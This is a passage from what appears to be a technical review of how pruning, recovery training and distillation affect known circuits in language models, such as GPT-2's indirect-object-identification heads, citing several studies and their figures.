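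That check matters because a score can overlook heads that work through other heads. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, report that attribution patching, a fast estimate of patching's effects, discards S-inhibition heads when it keeps only a small circuit. They kept those heads by using attribution patching for a rough first selection and a slower pruning method for the final one. They wanted to find circuits rather than make models smaller, but a developer who prunes by importance could lose the same heads.

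A pruning method can also fail by measuring the wrong thing. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a method that masks heads on reasoning problems and protects the weights of those whose absence does the most harm. But *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that pruning based on components' effects on the final answer token destroyed reasoning accuracy while barely changing perplexity. These scores also could not separate importance for reasoning from general importance. In groups smaller than about 100 neurons, the effects of single neurons cancelled out.

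### What recovery training does to a circuit

No published study seems to have traced a known circuit in a language model before pruning, immediately after it, and after recovery training. The closest work either changes a model's connections without making it smaller or studies image classifiers.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, alternated between cutting connections and training in eight language models, including GPT-2 small. Each round cuts up to 30% of the remaining connections between components, starting with the least important, and then trains a small set of added weights to restore the original outputs. If task accuracy or perplexity becomes more than about 5% worse, the procedure undoes the round and tries a smaller cut. Cutting a connection replaces its activity with activity from a prompt that has a different answer, so the heads stay in the model.

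On IOI, this left a circuit of 24 heads, 17 of which were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues named. It kept all three name movers but lost three of the eight backups. Senthil Kumar also tested function by changing the information that the S-inhibition heads pass on. This flipped the answer as predicted in 93% of cases, compared with 65% in the unmodified GPT-2. The trained circuit therefore still used the known mechanism, and seems to have depended on it more than the original model.

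Gradual cutting mattered most for the smallest circuits. Among circuits with 16 connections or fewer, median accuracy was 0.965 after repeated small cuts, 0.450 after five cuts, and 0.026 after a single cut. This suggests that training can preserve a mechanism more easily when each cut leaves most of it working, although nobody has tested whether this holds when pruning removes whole heads or layers.

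Training without any cuts barely changed how widely importance was spread over the connections. But the model was trained to match the original, which an uncut model already does, so it had almost nothing to learn. Retraining on labeled data is a stronger test, and Zhang's work on image classifiers shows that such retraining alone can change a model's internals.

Zhang's results also show that a pruned model can regain most of its accuracy and still be more fragile than the original. Replacing a random 10% of the components with their average activity left the original classifier with 76% of its accuracy. A copy that was retrained but not pruned kept 74%. Models that had lost 70% of their weights before retraining kept only 50% to 55%, although retraining had brought their accuracy to within a few points of the original's. Neither distillation nor retraining on labels fully repaired the fragility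 that pruning caused.

In language models, recovery training can erase most of the evidence of what pruning did. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that after removing a quarter of the layers and retraining, random selection did about as well as careful selection. With half the layers removed, the choice mattered much more. The best method scored 42.2 and random selection scored 20.5, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. In *Small LLMs* (2026), one pruned model had a perplexity above 24,000, yet after training on 50 billion tokens it performed about as well as models pruned by other methods. When models damaged to such different degrees end up with similar scores, those scores cannot show which functions survived pruning and which ones training rebuilt.

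### Should a smaller model compute in the same way?

Forcing a student to copy its teacher's maps can hurt its performance. In one set of experiments with the image generator, Bing and colleagues varied the weight the loss gave to matching the maps. FID, for which lower is better, was 38.73 with ordinary distillation, 37.73 with a weight of 0.5, 38.64 with 2 and 39.39 with 5. Matching the maps helped at the two lower weights but hurt at the highest.

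Matching attention maps can preserve a head's attention pattern without its function. Some DistilGPT-2 heads have maps that resemble those of name movers but don't favor the right name. Matching value vectors or head outputs makes this less likely, but similar outputs can still have different effects if later components process them differently.

A smaller model may also work better if it computes differently from its parent. A student with fewer layers may need to reach the same answer in fewer steps, and one with fewer heads may do better to drop backup heads than to weaken its main heads by merging them. For example, DistilGPT-2's head 4.1 promotes the wrong answer far less often than the teacher's head 9.1, and a penalty for differing from the teacher's head would have discouraged that improvement.

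A developer who only wants a capable small model therefore has little reason to insist on identical heads. Preserving functions matters more to someone who has studied the parent and wants the findings to apply to the student. For that, intervening on the student's heads must have the same effects as intervening on the parent's, even if their attention maps differ. Wadhwa and colleagues tested for this after training, but their loss measured only how similar the representations were. A loss that compared the effects of patching in the two models would target the function more directly, while still allowing the student to use different attention maps.
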